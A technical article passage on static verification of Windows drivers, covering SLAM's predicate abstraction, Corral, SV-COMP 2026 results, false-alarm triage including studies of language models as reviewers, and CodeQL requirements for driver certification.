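If a request is waiting, the driver releases the lock, processes the request and increments `nPackets`. The two counters then differ, so the loop repeats. If the queue is empty, the driver keeps the lock and the counters stay equal, so the loop ends and the last line releases the lock. The driver never takes the lock twice in a row, but a reader can confirm this only by noticing that the counters are equal exactly when the driver holds the lock.

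SLAM's first Boolean program does not track the counters. Bebop finds a path that takes the lock, skips the branch for a waiting request, repeats the loop and takes the lock again. This path is impossible in the C program, because the assignment has just made the counters equal and the loop repeats only if they differ. SLAM adds the predicate `nPackets == nPacketsOld` to rule out this path.

To translate the program again, it must work out how each statement affects the new predicate, and it uses a theorem prover for this. The assignment makes the predicate true. If the counters were equal before `nPackets++`, they differ afterwards. If they differed before it, they may or may not be equal afterwards, so the Boolean program makes a free choice. In the new program, Bebop finds that one of two things holds at the end of every pass:

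(locked and nPackets = nPacketsOld) or (unlocked and nPackets ≠ nPacketsOld)

A loop invariant is a statement that holds at the same point on every pass through the loop. This invariant rules out the error for any number of requests, although SLAM never tested a particular number. In a hand-guided proof, an engineer would normally have to supply the invariant, but SLAM derived it from the code.

SLAM usually needed one or two rounds to determine whether sample drivers followed the locking rule. A rule that depended on how values move between variables took four rounds.

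### What a pass proves, and why the loop may not end

If the Boolean program passes, the C program does too, because the translation only adds behaviour. Each translated statement allows every effect that the original could have on the predicates, and each branch that SLAM can't evaluate allows both directions. Every run of the C program therefore has a matching run of the Boolean program through the same lines. If some run of the driver reached the error, the matching run would too, and Bebop's exhaustive search would find it.

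This argument holds only within SLAM's model of the C language. Ball and Rajamani's original tools assumed that adding a number to a pointer gives a pointer to the same object. A real driver can write past the end of one object and overwrite the next, and passing the check doesn't guarantee how the driver behaves after that.

Each refinement rules out at least the impossible path that prompted it, but the process may still never end. Suppose i and j both start at zero. A driver takes a lock, adds one to both variables an unknown number of times, and then subtracts one from both until i is zero. It releases the lock only if j is also zero, which it always is, because i and j stay equal. If SLAM adds the predicate `i == j`, it can prove this quickly. But it could also rule out the impossible path with one pass through each loop by adding `j == 1`, the path with two passes by adding `j == 2`,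 and so on. If it keeps choosing predicates like these, it eliminates one path at a time and never finishes.

When SLAM runs out of time, it has already shown that its last counterexample is impossible (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010), so the developer has neither a proof nor a defect.

### Eight thousand runs

Each added predicate doubles the number of states in a Boolean program, so ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations of values at every line and thirty allow about a billion. Ball and Rajamani calculated that, in the worst case, the computation needed to translate and explore the program grows linearly with the program's size but exponentially with the number of predicates. Abstraction therefore avoids state explosion only when a rule needs few predicates. Bebop saves memory by storing sets of states as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. It analyses a function once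 for each relevant starting state and reuses the result at later calls.

The largest performance test in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* checked 100 drivers against 80 rules, for a total of 8,000 runs. The drivers totaled 450,000 lines of code, and the largest had about 30,000. SDV took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes per run. More than 97% of the runs ended in a pass or a reported defect.

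SDV finished a run every 13.5 seconds on average. If each run used one core and all eight cores were busy throughout, the test took 240 core-hours, or 108 core-seconds per run. At that rate, a company could check a typical driver against all 80 rules in about 18 minutes on an eight-core machine, which is fast enough to do every night.

Fewer than 240 runs stayed undecided. If 240 runs had all continued to the 20-minute limit, they would have used 80 core-hours, a third of the total, so a few hard checks may account for much of the computing time. Spread evenly, 240 undecided runs would leave each driver with two or three of its 80 rules unsettled, and no driver would have a verdict on every rule even though 97% of runs succeeded.

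The driver interface greatly affected how often SDV 2.0 reached a verdict. SDV gave no verdict on 3.5% of its checks of drivers for the older Windows Driver Model, compared with 0.04% for the newer Windows Driver Framework. Microsoft had designed the framework to be simpler for driver writers, and the work on SDV's rules had influenced the design.

### Large programs, linked data and concurrency

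SLAM gave useful results on programs of tens of thousands of lines, but larger programs usually need more predicates because they have more conditions that affect whether a rule is followed. Drivers are small enough to keep the number of predicates manageable, but a complete kernel isn't.

Data structures that grow while the driver runs cause a different problem. Suppose a driver keeps its requests in a linked list and must never complete the same request twice. Proving this requires a statement about every request in the list, however long the list gets. SLAM's predicates describe particular variables and the objects they point to, so no fixed set of predicates is enough for the proof.

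SLAM treats a driver as sequential, so it also leaves out many possible runs. Two sequences of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and the number grows rapidly with their length. Shaz Qadeer and Dinghao Wu reduced the problem by allowing at most two switches between the sequences, which leaves 20 orders. They encoded these as a sequential program that SLAM could check. Their method misses bugs that need more than two switches.

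For example, passing the check for the locking rule shows that a driver takes and releases the lock in alternation in each sequence, but not that it holds the lock whenever it changes shared data.

### BLAST, Yogi and Corral

SLAM builds a new Boolean program for each round of refinement and tracks the same predicates everywhere in that program. BLAST, a checker that a group at Berkeley introduced in 2002, avoids some of this work by "lazy abstraction". It keeps the parts of its search that an impossible path doesn't affect and refines the rest. Its developers also adopted Kenneth McMillan's method of using interpolants to find predicates and the places where they matter. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part of an impossible path, contradicts the second part, and mentions only what the two parts have in common. In the x > 0 example, the interpolant between the two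 tests is x ≤ 0, and the checker doesn't need it after the second test. Russia's Linux Driver Verification project continued work on BLAST from 2009, according to *Static Verification “Under The Hood”*.

SLAM's Boolean program covers everything the driver may do, so it suits proofs. Another kind of analysis follows some of the paths the driver can really take. This is effective at finding bugs but can't show that none exist. SLAM used a little of this second approach when it tested a counterexample against the C code. The developers of Yogi, a research project whose members included Rajamani, looked for more general ways to combine the two.

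Microsoft replaced SLAM with another engine, Corral, in the version of SDV for Windows 8.1. Lal and Qadeer argued in *Reachability Modulo Theories* that a verifier should look for a run that shows an error instead of a proof that there are no errors. Corral translates the program into logical formulas and gives them to the theorem prover Z3. Copying every function into the formulas at every call would make them enormous, so Corral copies functions in only as the search needs them. Lal, Qadeer and Lahiri called this stratified inlining in *A Solver for Reachability Modulo Theories*. According to Reid (2020), in a piece with the same title, the tool raises its bound on loops and function calls until it finds a bug or reaches a set limit.

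Corral may find a bug, prove that there is none, or explore everything within the limit without doing either. In the last case it reports "no bugs found", which, like a pass from CBMC with a fixed bound, holds only within the limit.

Limiting the number of passes through a loop can even hide bugs outside the loop. Suppose a driver clears a table of 256 entries in a loop and then forgets to release a lock. With a limit of ten passes, the checker stops every run inside the loop and never reaches the code after it. Many tools in a software verification competition used a limit of ten for every loop. Lal and Qadeer (2014), in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, found that most of their test programs had long-running loops, and that a single limit high enough for all of them made the search require too much computation. They used a quick analysis of the code to choose a separate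 limit for each loop.

SLAM has no such limit, so in principle it can get past any loop. But in Lal and Qadeer's experiments, it timed out when a defect lay beyond a long-running loop. SLAM's stronger guarantee had no practical value for those defects because it applies only when the check finishes.

Corral's first trials inside SDV were fast but produced too many false alarms and missed too many defects, partly because the tool simplified arithmetic for speed. It treated C's 32-bit numbers as ordinary whole numbers and operations on individual bits as unknown functions. Drivers often store yes-or-no information in single bits of a number. If a driver sets such a bit when it takes a lock and tests the bit before releasing it, a checker that doesn't model bit operations may wrongly allow the test to fail. Using exact 32-bit arithmetic everywhere was too slow, so Lal and Qadeer wrote an analysis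 to find where it was needed and used whole numbers elsewhere.

Memory posed a similar problem. A checker can represent the driver's memory as one large array, which is accurate but slow, or as a separate array for each type and field, which is fast but sometimes wrong. Suppose a driver stores 1 in a field and passes the field's address to a function that adds one to it. With separate arrays, the function updates the array for plain integers but the driver reads the array for that field, so the driver gets 1 instead of 2. Lal and Qadeer merged two arrays only when, as here, they could tell from the code that both can refer to the same memory.

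Most tools of this kind, including SLAM, relied on a pointer analysis that normally assumes that two pointers supplied from outside the driver never refer to the same object. Windows can supply pointers that do, and Lal and Qadeer found many more defects than SLAM just by dropping the assumption. SLAM's passes therefore covered only the runs that its memory model allowed, although it searched those exhaustively.

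They tested the revised engine on more than 5,000 checks of real drivers, which took over 350 hours of computing, or about four minutes each. It kept much of Corral's speed advantage, found more defects than SLAM and raised fewer false alarms, and the SDV team adopted it. The change suited developers who wanted to find bugs, but a check that reported no defect was now weaker evidence that a driver obeyed a rule, unless Corral had completed a proof. Microsoft's *Q Program Verifier* describes an extension called Duality that lets Corral construct such proofs for loops of any length, but Corral uses the bounded search by default.

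### Linux drivers in the 2026 competition

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) publicly measures what automatic checkers can do. Each task consists of a complete program, a property and the known correct answer. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, reported on 36,402 tasks in C. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

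A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels the points from 16 correct ones. For many tasks, a tool must also supply evidence, called a witness, such as a loop invariant or a path to the error, and it earns points only if a separate program confirms the witness.

SV-COMP (2026) published results for several groups of tasks made from Linux drivers. The largest group has 2,318 tasks, of which 2,122 are correct and 196 contain a violation. As in SLAM, the tools check whether any run can reach a particular error function. The table gives the scores of five tools that their developers still support. Its last row covers a group of tasks from other system software.

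| Tasks | Number | Maximum score | Mopsa | Goblint | CPAchecker | UAutomizer | Symbiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers: can a run reach the error? | 2,318 | 4,440 | 3,456 | 3,132 | 2,891 | 2,731 | 1,328 |
| The same question for very large drivers | 8 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers: is every use of memory valid? | 142 | 146 | 8 | 8 | 41 | 2 | 68 |
| Drivers: does every run end? | 215 | 257 | 32 | 6 | 125 | 201 | 87 |
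| Intel TDX module: can a run reach the error? | 836 | 1,014 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

Mopsa has the highest score on the question closest to SDV's, with 78% of the possible points. Mopsa and Goblint rely mainly on abstract interpretation, which computes a set of possible values for the variables at each line, such as a range from 0 to 255. It does this without SLAM's cycle of counterexamples and refinement. CPAchecker, from a group in Munich, combines many techniques, including CEGAR, predicate abstraction and bounded model checking.

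A tool can score well without finding any bugs. Goblint earned all 3,132 of its competition points for proofs, none of them wrong. It proved 1,566 drivers correct, 74% of the total, but identified none of the 196 faulty ones. The ranking reverses on the memory tasks, because 138 of the 142 contain a violation. Symbiotic, which follows individual paths using symbolic values instead of specific inputs, comes first among the five tools there. A company that wants both to prove drivers correct and to find bugs has reason to run more than one tool.

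Penalties for wrong answers can exceed the points a tool earns for correct ones. CBMC, the bounded model checker described earlier, took part without support from its developers and scored −4,843 on the 2,318 driver tasks. With these penalties, a score that low requires at least 152 wrong answers. The best tools made far fewer mistakes, even across all the C tasks. CPAchecker solved 21,632 of them, or 59%, with four false alarms and no wrong proofs. UAutomizer won the overall ranking, which balances the categories, with 16,550 solved tasks, seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. So a tool that uses a sound method can still give a wrong verdict, because the tool itself can have bugs.

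These scores don't show that today's tools do worse than SDV. Its 97% included verdicts that nobody had confirmed as correct, and its engineers had adjusted the rules and the environment model to suit the engine. The competition scores may also overstate the tools' ability, because the tasks are public and teams can repeatedly run their tools on them and fix errors before the final evaluation.

Success with drivers also doesn't extend to all low-level code. The Intel TDX module isolates virtual machines from the rest of a computer, and SV-COMP has 836 tasks based on it. CPAchecker scored highest on these tasks, with 71 points, or 7% of the maximum, and most tools scored zero or less. Beyer and Strejček concluded that even the best verifiers are "far from solving all benchmarks".

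## Sorting true defects from false alarms

The competition deducts points for false alarms. In a company, they take up developers' time, because someone has to read each report and decide whether the violation can really happen. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, said they spend about ten minutes on each alarm, and that a second reviewer spends another ten if the first judges it false.

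### From trace to verdict

SDV reports the driver function that returns early with its lock held as a trace through the source code. The developer checks whether the real system could take each step. The only step in doubt is the failed request for memory, and the kernel can refuse memory, so the defect is real. The fix is to release the lock before the early return.

The false alarm from the overly permissive stub has a similar trace, but a developer can dismiss it after looking up the real copying function, which never returns 7.

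Longer traces take more work to check. Infer, a static analyser developed at Facebook, found a place where the encryption library OpenSSL used a pointer that could be null. The trace had 61 steps, and the null value came from several function calls down.

A dismissed report comes back on the next run unless the tool keeps a record. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) explains that Coverity, a company that turned a research bug-finder into a product in 2002, stores each verdict in a database and reapplies it when the same report recurs. Many tools also let a developer suppress a warning, but a suppression left in place after it is no longer needed may later hide a real defect. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning because the code had changed.

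### How often SDV was right

In 2006, driver developers acknowledged 75–80% of the SDV reports that Ball and colleagues investigated with them as real defects. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that 90% of the defects SDV 2.0 reported on WDM drivers were real, as were 98% of those on drivers for the newer framework (WDF). The non-result rates were 3.5% for WDM and 0.04% for WDF.

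SDV 2.0 contained a new version of the SLAM engine. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) compared it with the old version on test suites that Microsoft's quality teams maintained. In this table, KMDF is the kernel-mode part of the framework.

| Release and engine | WDM: false reports | WDM: non-results | KMDF: false reports | KMDF: non-results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDV 1.6, old engine | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 285 of 4,692 (6%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 31 of 3,111 (1%) |
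| SDV 2.0, old engine | 51 of 564 (9%) | 123 of 5,727 (2.1%) | 0 of 271 | 2 of 5,202 (0.04%) |
| SDV 2.0, new engine | 2 of 512 (0.4%) | 187 of 5,727 (3.3%) | 0 of 271 | 2 of 5,202 (0.04%) |

The paper's headline result is that false alarms on WDM drivers fell from 25.7% to under 4%. Ball and colleagues counted non-results as false alarms, so the 25.7% adds the 19.7% of reports that were false to the 6% of checks that gave no result. These percentages have different denominators, so their sum isn't a share of either reports or checks. The two figures are more informative separately.

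Much of the improvement came from changes outside the engine. With the old engine in both releases, false reports fell from 19.7% to 9% on WDM drivers and to zero on KMDF drivers. Ball and colleagues credited the KMDF result to better rules and environment modeling. The new engine cut false reports on WDM drivers from 9% to 0.4%.

### What the new engine changed

SLAM's refinement cycle, CEGAR, should eliminate impossible counterexamples, but Ball and colleagues wrote that it may fail because the problem is undecidable, because the engine may run out of time or memory, or because the approximations it makes to save time may leave it unable to rule out a particular path. The team worked mainly on the approximations.

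The old engine translated each C statement into the Boolean program separately, which could lose information between statements. In this fragment, based on an example in the paper, the error is impossible because x always ends up equal to y + 1:

```c
x = y;
x = x + 1;
if (x == y + 2) error;
```

Suppose the engine tracks only the predicate `x == y + 2`, which is false after the first statement. The second statement adds one to x, so the predicate becomes true only if x was equal to y + 1 before. The Boolean program doesn't record whether it was, so it allows either value and can reach the error. The old engine needed another round of refinement to add the predicate `x == y + 1`. The new engine translates the two assignments together, computes that x ends at y + 1, and sets `x == y + 2` to false without an extra predicate.

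The team also changed how SLAM analyzes a suspicious path. The old engine followed the path forward and took new predicates from the first contradiction it found. Sometimes it already had all those predicates, in which case it tried once to refine the Boolean program and then stopped. The new engine can also work backwards from the error, and if one contradiction yields no new predicates, it checks for others along the same path. The forward pass records what each pointer refers to, and the backward pass uses this record. Without it, an assignment through a pointer that might refer to any of ten variables would split the formula into ten cases.

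These changes turned only five of the old engine's false reports into proofs and nearly all the others into non-results. A non-result spares the developer from reading a misleading trace but leaves open whether the driver obeys the rule.

Another 64 checks passed with the old engine but ran out of time or memory with the new one. Ball and colleagues had strong evidence that the old engine had passed these drivers wrongly, because its Boolean program left out some of the C program's behaviour. They called this "false verification", though they didn't investigate each case. They noticed the problem by running both engines on the same checks. A developer with only the old engine would have seen an ordinary pass. The new engine may have missed defects too, since it passed two checks in which the old one had found what they classed as true defects.

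### The same checker on cleaner drivers

The share of reports that are true also depends on how many defects the drivers contain. Suppose a checker catches every real violation and raises a false alarm on 0.6% of the checks where there is none. A company runs 1,000 checks on new drivers, fixes most of the defects, and then runs another 1,000 checks.

| | New drivers | After most fixes |
|---|---|---|
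| Real violations, all reported | 50 | 5 |
| Checks without a violation | 950 | 995 |
| False alarms (0.6% of those checks) | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Share of reports that are true | 90% | 46% |

The checker is as accurate as before, but more than half of its reports are now false. As a company fixes its code, the checker must therefore raise fewer false alarms per check to keep the same share of true reports.

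The effect also limits how well a published rate predicts a new user's results. In the WDM test suite, about 9% of checks found a true defect, partly because the suite included drivers with deliberately inserted bugs. On drivers with fewer bugs, a smaller share of the same engine's reports would have been true. The difference in test drivers may be one reason the paper's 99.6% for SDV 2.0 is so much higher than the article's 90%, though neither publication explains the gap.

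### When developers stop reading

By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed Coverity's analyser. Bessey and colleagues found that false alarms easily cause trouble once they exceed 30% of reports. People ignore the tool and overlook the true reports among the false ones. As their trust falls, they dismiss complicated reports without much thought, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false alarms on its established checks. The first few reports had the most influence, and users tended to write off the tool if about three in a row were false. These figures come from commercial experience rather than an experiment, but 46% true reports would be far outside Coverity's limits.

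Users also rejected true reports. When the tool found code that wrote just past the end of an array, one programmer answered, "No, ANSI lets you write 1 past the end of the array." The C standard allows a program to compute that address but not to write to it. Users called a report false if they didn't understand it. Bessey and colleagues had expected better technology to eliminate false alarms, but this behaviour changed their minds. For years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors because it couldn't explain the errors to many users, though it could find them without much difficulty. A company's count of "false positives" therefore partly measures how clear the reports are.

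Facebook's experience suggests that when developers see a report also affects whether they fix it. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano and colleagues (2019) say they first ran Infer every night on the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers. They believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target, yet developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms.

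Developers said that a nightly report interrupted other work and often concerned code they no longer worked on, whereas during review they were already thinking about the change. The nightly run reported old defects and the review comments covered new ones, which may be easier to fix, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But it shows that a low false-alarm rate isn't enough to get defects fixed.

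Distefano and colleagues stopped making claims about false-alarm rates, since nobody could judge every report on code that changed so quickly. They tracked how many reports led to action and how many missed bugs were found in other ways. They also accepted more false alarms where a missed bug would do more harm. Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser, comments directly on a code change only for its most reliable categories of alarm. It sends less reliable ones to a security engineer on call and leaves the rest on a list that specialists search.

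### The price of a quiet tool

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to report less. A tool can skip code it handles badly, or hide any report whose trace is longer than some limit. Such filters can't distinguish a false alarm from a true defect that looks doubtful, so they usually remove both. For example, in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), refined security queries for Java removed over 80% of the false alarms that the researchers had reviewed, but only 15.79% of those in the full set, and they lost one in eight of the known true defects.

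A more precise analysis can remove false alarms without hiding true defects. For example, when SLAM's new engine translated two assignments together, it ruled out an impossible path without excluding any possible ones. Such improvements take research and often more computing time, whereas filters are quick and easy to add.

Coverity chose to make its tool unsound. Bessey and colleagues argued that this let them start with the easy cases and scale to millions of lines, skipping assembly code or whole files where necessary. Facebook made a similar choice with RacerD, which looks for unprotected access to shared data by parallel threads. Its developers gave up trying to prove that such errors were absent and instead proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real errors. In the year to March 2018, Facebook's developers made over 2,500 fixes in response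 to RacerD's reports.

The main objection to unsound tools is that nobody sees what they miss. A bug made Coverity's early research tool ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. A clean result from an unsound tool also gives little reason to stop testing. Sound tools can miss violations too, as SLAM's false verifications show, but those misses are faults that engineers can look for and correct, whereas an unsound tool may miss violations by design.

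The choice depends on what people will do when the tool reports nothing. A team that only wants more bugs to fix loses little by using an unsound tool, since each true report is useful even if the tool misses other defects. Missed defects matter much more to a company that intends to accept a driver because the tool found nothing. A company that makes a check compulsory still has a reason to prefer queries with few false alarms, because developers can't ignore the results.

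### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now do some of this sorting, but they can also dismiss real defects or accept false alarms. Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 alarms from Tencent's own analyser about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero. Of these alarms, 328 were false and 105 were real.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
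|---|---|---|
| Plain question to Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4, told to reason step by step | 25% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4, given worked examples | 72% | 26% |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| LineVul, an older trained classifier | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy is a poor guide when most alarms are false. LineVul labeled every alarm false, so it missed every real bug, yet its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the alarms were false. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, when prompted with plain questions, were 50% and 40% accurate but kept most of the real bugs.

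LLM4PFA uses static analysis to collect the conditions along the path reported in an alarm, and a language model to help judge whether that path is possible. SLAM also checks whether its counterexamples are possible, but it uses a theorem prover, so its dismissals have a stronger basis. Even the best version of LLM4PFA dismissed about one real bug in eight, which falls short of the 90% detection rate that Du and colleagues say companies expect. They suggested that it could replace one round of human review but not all of it. It costs at most $0.12 per alarm, and explanations written by language models cut a reviewer's time from about ten minutes to three. Du and colleagues took the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so their results can't show how often people dismiss real bugs.

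Xiong and Zhang used agents to sort the alarms, since agents can open other files and gather evidence before deciding. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs, ordinary analysers had flagged over 92% of the harmless cases. The best agent reduced this to 6.3%. On more recent C and C++ alarms, SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, recognised 95.5% of the false alarms, and 95.5% of its dismissals were correct.

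Even with those two rates, the agent may dismiss a serious share of the real bugs. Suppose ten of 100 alarms are real. The agent would dismiss about 86 of the 90 false alarms and, if its dismissals were correct at the same rate, about four of the ten real bugs. Xiong and Zhang warned that aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities. Both teams used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

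An analyser's mistakes can also mislead language models. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some prompts included a false note from an analyser. Notes that described a missing safety check as present lowered the share of real vulnerabilities the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that described an existing check as missing never lowered accuracy significantly, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

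An analyser whose stub can't fail may produce a false assurance, and a model that reads it may then overlook the defect. Telling the models to treat assurances with suspicion helped at first, but the improvement didn't hold up on new data. Liu and Gao had more success when they made a model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showed it which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy when given false assurances by 12 points, while a second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

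## Making the check a condition of signing a Windows driver

Microsoft digitally signs drivers that pass the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), and Windows checks for this signature before it loads a driver into the kernel. A driver fails certification if CodeQL reports a violation of any "must-fix" query. A false alarm from one of these queries would block a correct driver, so Microsoft uses only precise queries for this. The vendor must also run a longer list of "must-run" queries, but their reports don't block the driver.

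### From source code to signature

The vendor runs the analysis on its own machines and keeps the source code. Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code* and its related pages describe these steps:

1. The vendor installs the versions of CodeQL and the queries that Microsoft has chosen for the Windows release. For Windows 11 26H1, these are CodeQL 2.24.1, version 1.8.2 of the driver queries and version 0.0.4 of Microsoft's general C++ queries.
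2. CodeQL runs the driver's normal build command, reads the source files as they compile, and stores the program in a database.
3. CodeQL runs the must-run queries, which include the must-fix ones, and writes its findings to a results file.
4. A program called dvl.exe condenses the findings into a Driver Verification Log.
5. The vendor copies the log to a test machine. There the Static Tools Logo Test, one of the tests in Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit, reads the log and passes or fails the driver.
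6. The vendor sends Microsoft the compiled driver and the kit's results. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it.

For a driver called mydriver, steps 2 to 4 take three commands. The `recommended` suite in the second command is the same as the must-run suite for 26H1.

```
codeql database create D:\db --language=cpp --source-root=D:\mydriver
    --command="msbuild /t:rebuild D:\mydriver\mydriver.sln"

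codeql database analyze D:\db
    microsoft/windows-drivers:windows-driver-suites/recommended.qls
    --format=sarifv2.1.0 --output=D:\mydriver\mydriver.sarif

dvl.exe /manualCreate mydriver X64 /sarifPath D:\mydriver
```

The Static Tools Logo Test reads a file rather than analysing the driver, and Microsoft's document *Static Tools Logo Test* gives its expected running time as five minutes. Each step therefore gives Microsoft different, fairly narrow evidence.

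| Step | What Microsoft can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Database and analysis | Nothing yet, because the results stay with the vendor | Whether the vendor analysed all of the driver's code |
| Driver Verification Log | The vendor has results for a driver with this name and processor type | Whether the code analysed is the code in the compiled driver |
| Static Tools Logo Test | The log has the required results and no must-fix violations | Defects that no must-fix query describes |
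| Other Hardware Lab Kit tests | The compiled driver worked in the runs that took place | Paths that those runs didn't take |
| Submission | An identified company is responsible for the driver, and the scan found no malware | Whether the driver is correct |

The link between the log and the compiled driver looks weak. The log contains no source code, and the vendor types the driver's name into the command that creates the log. In a 2026 post on OSR's forum, *Lost in CodeQL Land when setting up my VM lab for HLK*, a developer who built his release driver on a cloud server asked whether he could create the CodeQL database on his own computer from the same source. Microsoft's instructions don't cover this, nor do they describe a step that compares the log with the compiled file. A vendor could submit a log from last month's code by mistake, or deliberately analyse a cleaned-up copy.

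A driver can also pass without the tool ever reaching a verdict on it. A log without results for the must-run queries fails the test, but Microsoft's *Creating a driver verification log* describes timeouts and other unsuccessful results as acceptable. That allowance made sense for SDV, which sometimes ran out of time or memory on a correct driver.

### What the must-fix queries catch

For Windows 11 26H1, Microsoft lists 95 must-run queries, of which 31 are must-fix. There were only seven must-fix queries in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *CodeQL and the Static Tools Logo Test*. Most of the 31 describe mistakes that a programmer could make in any C or C++ program. Here are simplified examples of three of them:

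```c
/* 1. The counter is too small for its limit */
for (UCHAR i = 0; i < length; i++)     /* length is a 32-bit number */
    table[i] = 0;

/* 2. The overflow test can never succeed */
if (a + b < a)                         /* a and b are unsigned 16-bit numbers */
    return STATUS_INTEGER_OVERFLOW;
total = a + b;                         /* total is also 16 bits */

/* 3. The code treats a result code as true or false */
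if (OpenChannel())                     /* returns an HRESULT: 0 is success */
    UseChannel();
```

In the first example, `i` is an 8-bit number, so it can't exceed 255. If `length` is 300, `i` wraps around to zero after 255 and the loop never ends, which in the kernel can hang the machine. The query `comparison-with-wider-type` looks for loops that compare a counter with a number of a wider type.

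The programmer in the second example expected an overflowing sum to wrap around and become smaller than `a`. But C converts 16-bit numbers to a larger type before adding them. With `a` at 65,535 and `b` at 1, the comparison uses 65,536, which isn't less than `a`, so the test doesn't detect the overflow. The next line stores the sum in 16 bits, where it becomes zero. If the driver uses `total` as the size of a buffer, it will allocate too little memory and may write past the end. `bad-addition-overflow-check` catches this faulty test.

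An HRESULT is a Windows result code in which zero means success and negative numbers mean failure. C treats zero as false and every other number as true, so the third example skips `UseChannel` after an ordinary success and calls it after a failure. `hresult-boolean-conversion` reports code that mixes up the two conventions.

A query can recognise all three mistakes from a few lines of code and the types of the variables, without working out how the kernel calls the driver or which paths are possible. This helps to keep false alarms rare. Microsoft says it picked the must-fix queries because its testing produced "nearly zero false positives", but it gives no figures. A vendor who finds a false alarm can report it by email or on GitHub, but marking it as suppressed in the source code doesn't affect the certification test.

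Some of the other 64 queries check for more serious or more specific driver defects, such as using memory after freeing it or running at the wrong interrupt level. Microsoft tells vendors to review these findings and fix the real bugs, but the certification test can't enforce that, so a certified driver may have a use-after-free report in its log.

### Exempt drivers and faults in the test

The requirement covers kernel-mode drivers except graphics drivers. In September 2024 Microsoft expected to extend it to graphics drivers and user-mode drivers, but its current guidance still recommends CodeQL for graphics drivers and does not require it. The exception is large because nearly every PC runs a graphics driver.

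*Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification* (Eze, 2025) extended the checks in July 2025 to software drivers, which don't operate a device, and filter drivers, which intercept requests to other drivers. It named antivirus and anti-cheat drivers in particular and introduced the must-run list. Earlier guidance had described the requirement as covering all kernel-mode drivers except graphics drivers, so some vendors may have thought it applied to them before the test covered their drivers. In *Raising the bar together* (2026), Microsoft promised more automated analysis and further changes to the certification requirements as part of its Driver Quality Initiative.

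Vendors have also had to deal with inconsistencies in the test kit. The developer on OSR's forum found that the kit for Windows 11 25H2 included the Static Tools Logo Test, which his driver failed on both x64 and ARM64 processors. The kit for 26H1 on ARM64 didn't include the test. He had last certified the driver in June 2025, without CodeQL, and was now unsure how many databases and logs he needed for four builds.

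A fault in the May 2026 kit for Windows 11 25H2 made the test reject valid logs, reporting that they didn't meet a version requirement. Microsoft told vendors to run CodeQL and create the log as usual, then apply waiver 320241, which lets a submission proceed despite the failed test. The waiver is sensible, since otherwise no affected vendor could release a driver. But until Microsoft repairs the kit, the automatic result no longer shows whether a log is valid.

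### How SDV left certification

Before CodeQL, the Static Tools Logo Test read logs from SDV and from Code Analysis, an older and simpler Microsoft tool also known as PREfast for Drivers. Microsoft required logs from one or both for server certification. For a time, vendors needed all three tools. In *Fix SDV/CodeQL log generation* (2021), an exchange about drivers for the Xen virtualisation system, a developer wrote that the log for Windows Server 2022 had to include results from CodeQL, Code Analysis and SDV.

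When Microsoft retired SDV in 2024, it said that CodeQL worked on more kinds of driver project, didn't depend on Microsoft's own build system, and had a query language that made new checks easier to write. It also said that GitHub already had a team maintaining the engine. Microsoft acknowledged that there was "still a ways to go" before CodeQL matched SDV's queries and ease of use. CodeQL can't read SDV's rules, which are SLIC automata rather than database queries, so engineers would have to rewrite each rule they wanted to keep. At the time of the announcement, Microsoft had converted the Code Analysis rules that server certification required, and it planned to convert some SDV rules later.

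SDV didn't disappear from certification at once. A vendor certifying a driver only for Windows Server 2022 or earlier still had to submit SDV logs. If the vendor also certified the driver for Windows Server 2025, it could submit CodeQL results and receive a waiver for the older systems.

Few of the developers who replied to the announcement defended SDV in its current state. One said running it had become "very problematic". Another blamed Microsoft for neglecting a decent set of tools until hardly anyone would mind losing them, and complained that SDV and Code Analysis now missed serious errors they had once caught. Even if a checker's rules stay the same, it needs continual maintenance because compilers, header files and build systems change.

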